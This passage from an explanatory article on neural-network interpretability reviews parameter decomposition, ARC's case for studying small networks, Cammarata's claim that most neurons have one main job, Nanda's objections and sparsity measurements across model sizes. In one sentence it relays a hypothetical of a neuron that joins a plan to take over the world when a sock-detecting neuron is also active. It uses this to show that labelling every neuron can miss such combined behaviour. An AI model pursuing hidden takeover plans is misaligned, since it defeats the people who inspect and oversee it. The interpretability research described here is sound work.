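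This is somewhat surprising, because a larger network also has more room to memorise the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the rule can be implemented with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. They read their results as evidence that training tends to find the simpler solution. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, but the networks' internal values support this reading. When the task description was a few examples, a linear probe could not tell from the description itself which modules were in use. A probe on the network's third layer could recover the modules and their strengths, explaining 90% of the variation, so the network had apparently identified the modules before combining them.

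The result holds only if every module occurs in training and every group of modules is sometimes combined with a module outside the group. The same two conditions applied to the 40 ingredients. Making the network larger doesn't remove these conditions, because the information has to come from the training set.

Language models probably face both situations at once. Ordinary addition is useful in many kinds of text, and Llama uses it even to answer questions about months. An unusual operation that shares little with the rest of the text has to compete, as the inserted tasks did in OLMo. Experiments that train a model on a single task show neither effect.

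### A decomposition method that outgrew toy models

Training on many tasks may also make a network easier to separate into parts, because different inputs then need different weights. Parameter decomposition relies on this. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split each weight matrix into pieces that add up to the original. Each piece computes one weighted sum of its inputs and outputs multiples of that number.

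The ingredient network has an example of such a piece. Its two neurons receive a − b and b − a, so both depend only on a − b, and a single piece contains all four input weights. Removing the piece changes nothing for salt and sugar, which have the same type and so give a − b = 0, but the network needs it for salt and vinegar. The piece corresponds to comparing two types, which neither neuron does alone.

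Nobody knows a real network's pieces in advance, so the method searches for them by gradient descent, trying to use as few as possible for any given input. Removing any combination of the other pieces should barely change the network's output. This is a stricter test than removing them all together. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, but removing either one does. Braun and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging removals and train the pieces so that even these barely change the output.

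Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms from toy models, including some that shared neurons through superposition. The new version works on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Braun and colleagues report that most of the model's pieces have a recognisable function, and that some functions in the attention layers are spread over several heads. They also used their understanding of the pieces to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons.

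So the method has moved from toy models to a complete but small language model. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B is nearly 500 times as large. The method has identified parts of the smaller model for further study but does not yet explain that model. Which parts it finds depends on how it defines simplicity, and Braun and colleagues are not confident that their definition is the best one.

The method assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. This assumption suits a language model, which does not use what it learned about emoticons to add numbers. It may suit ARC's 432-parameter network less well, because nearly every neuron matters to that network's one task. A method that works on a larger model could therefore fail on a smaller one.

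### Whether small networks have to come first

ARC's argument for studying small networks is that anyone who hopes to understand a model with billions of parameters fully should first find models with hundreds of parameters easy. It rests on three premises:

- A general method for fully explaining trained networks has to work on small ones too.
- A network with hundreds of parameters is no harder to explain fully than one with billions.
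- No existing method fully explains the 432-parameter network.

If all three are true, no existing method can fully explain a large language model, and researchers can find out what is missing much more easily by studying the small network.

The failure on the 432-parameter network is well documented, but ARC chose to require that methods be general. Someone who cares only about language models could accept a method that relies on features of language models and fails on other networks.

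The premise about difficulty is the most open to dispute. A network with few neurons may have to use each one for several purposes. The 432-parameter network has 16, six fewer than ARC's hand-built design for the same task. A network with neurons to spare could use a separate neuron for each purpose, and its individual neurons might then be easier to understand than those of the tiny network.

Having enough neurons does not guarantee such a tidy arrangement. Newgas's networks spread each answer over many neurons even when they had enough to give every pair of inputs its own neuron. Whether the neurons of large language models are tidy has to be measured, and was publicly disputed in late 2026.

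### One main job per neuron

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to convert the neurons' values into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

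In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. He had helped make the original case for superposition, but now thinks that neurons mostly group related things, and that the relation is sometimes hard to see. For instance, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* describes how the cat-and-car neuron responds to V-shapes, including flames and the faces of foxes.

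Neurons in models such as Qwen3-32B can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of the poles have one main job, the essay's central figure, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the central figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one includes.

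In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A better comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Since the model has not changed, the difference must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

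The essay supports only part of the reply to ARC. Cammarata says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. But he also trained image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Where a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. He did not find unrelated concepts packed together in the smaller networks. If the same were true down to 16 neurons, crowding would not explain why the 432-parameter network is so hard to interpret. These were image networks, though, so the same may not be true of ARC's.

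### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, first author of the study of modular addition and now head of interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The 90% figure is vulnerable to this objection because an ingenious reader can find a common theme in many sets of examples. A theme found afterwards proves little unless it also predicts new cases.

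Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about completeness. He thinks it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. The article gives the example of a hypothetical neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. This far-fetched example describes a synergy. As with the inputs of XOR, a correct label for every neuron need not reveal what two of them do together, so labels are closer to g than to F.

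### Testing the claim

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict the neurons' activity. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they examined, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong responses word by word. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible repair of this kind could.

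This partly answers the complaint about loose themes. A description that merely sounded right would not predict new text so well, but over a quarter of the repairable damage remained. Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's roles by the circuits it takes part in. By that definition, most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some were truly polysemantic.

Two studies by other groups support a similar conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program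 John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the word "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Similarly, a neuron in a modular-addition network that responds to 5, 13 and 21 looks arbitrary until one knows that it follows a wave.

### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

Even if every neuron has one clear job, a complete explanation has to cover all the neurons that contribute to an answer. Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs only a small share of its neurons at any moment. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

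inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how this changes with size. The study covered 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the results were:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | 14,000 |
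| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | 286,000 |

The larger model needs about twenty times as many neurons, though they make up a smaller share of its total. The number of neurons needed also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary (non-expert) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. The study is a first post by newcomers to the forum LessWrong, and it tests sparsity, not Cammarata's 90% figure.

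inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that is always active untouched, and if its neurons are included, the share is about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. It is unclear whether this also applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

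Going by these measurements, a typical neuron in a large model may well be easier to describe than one of the 11 unexplained neurons in ARC's network. But a full account of how the largest Gemma model predicts one token would involve about 286,000 neurons and the ways they combine, and predicting the next token would involve a different set. ARC's premise is much more plausible for a full account of a prediction than for a single neuron. Clear labels alone would not meet ARC's standard, because they give no estimate of the model's accuracy.
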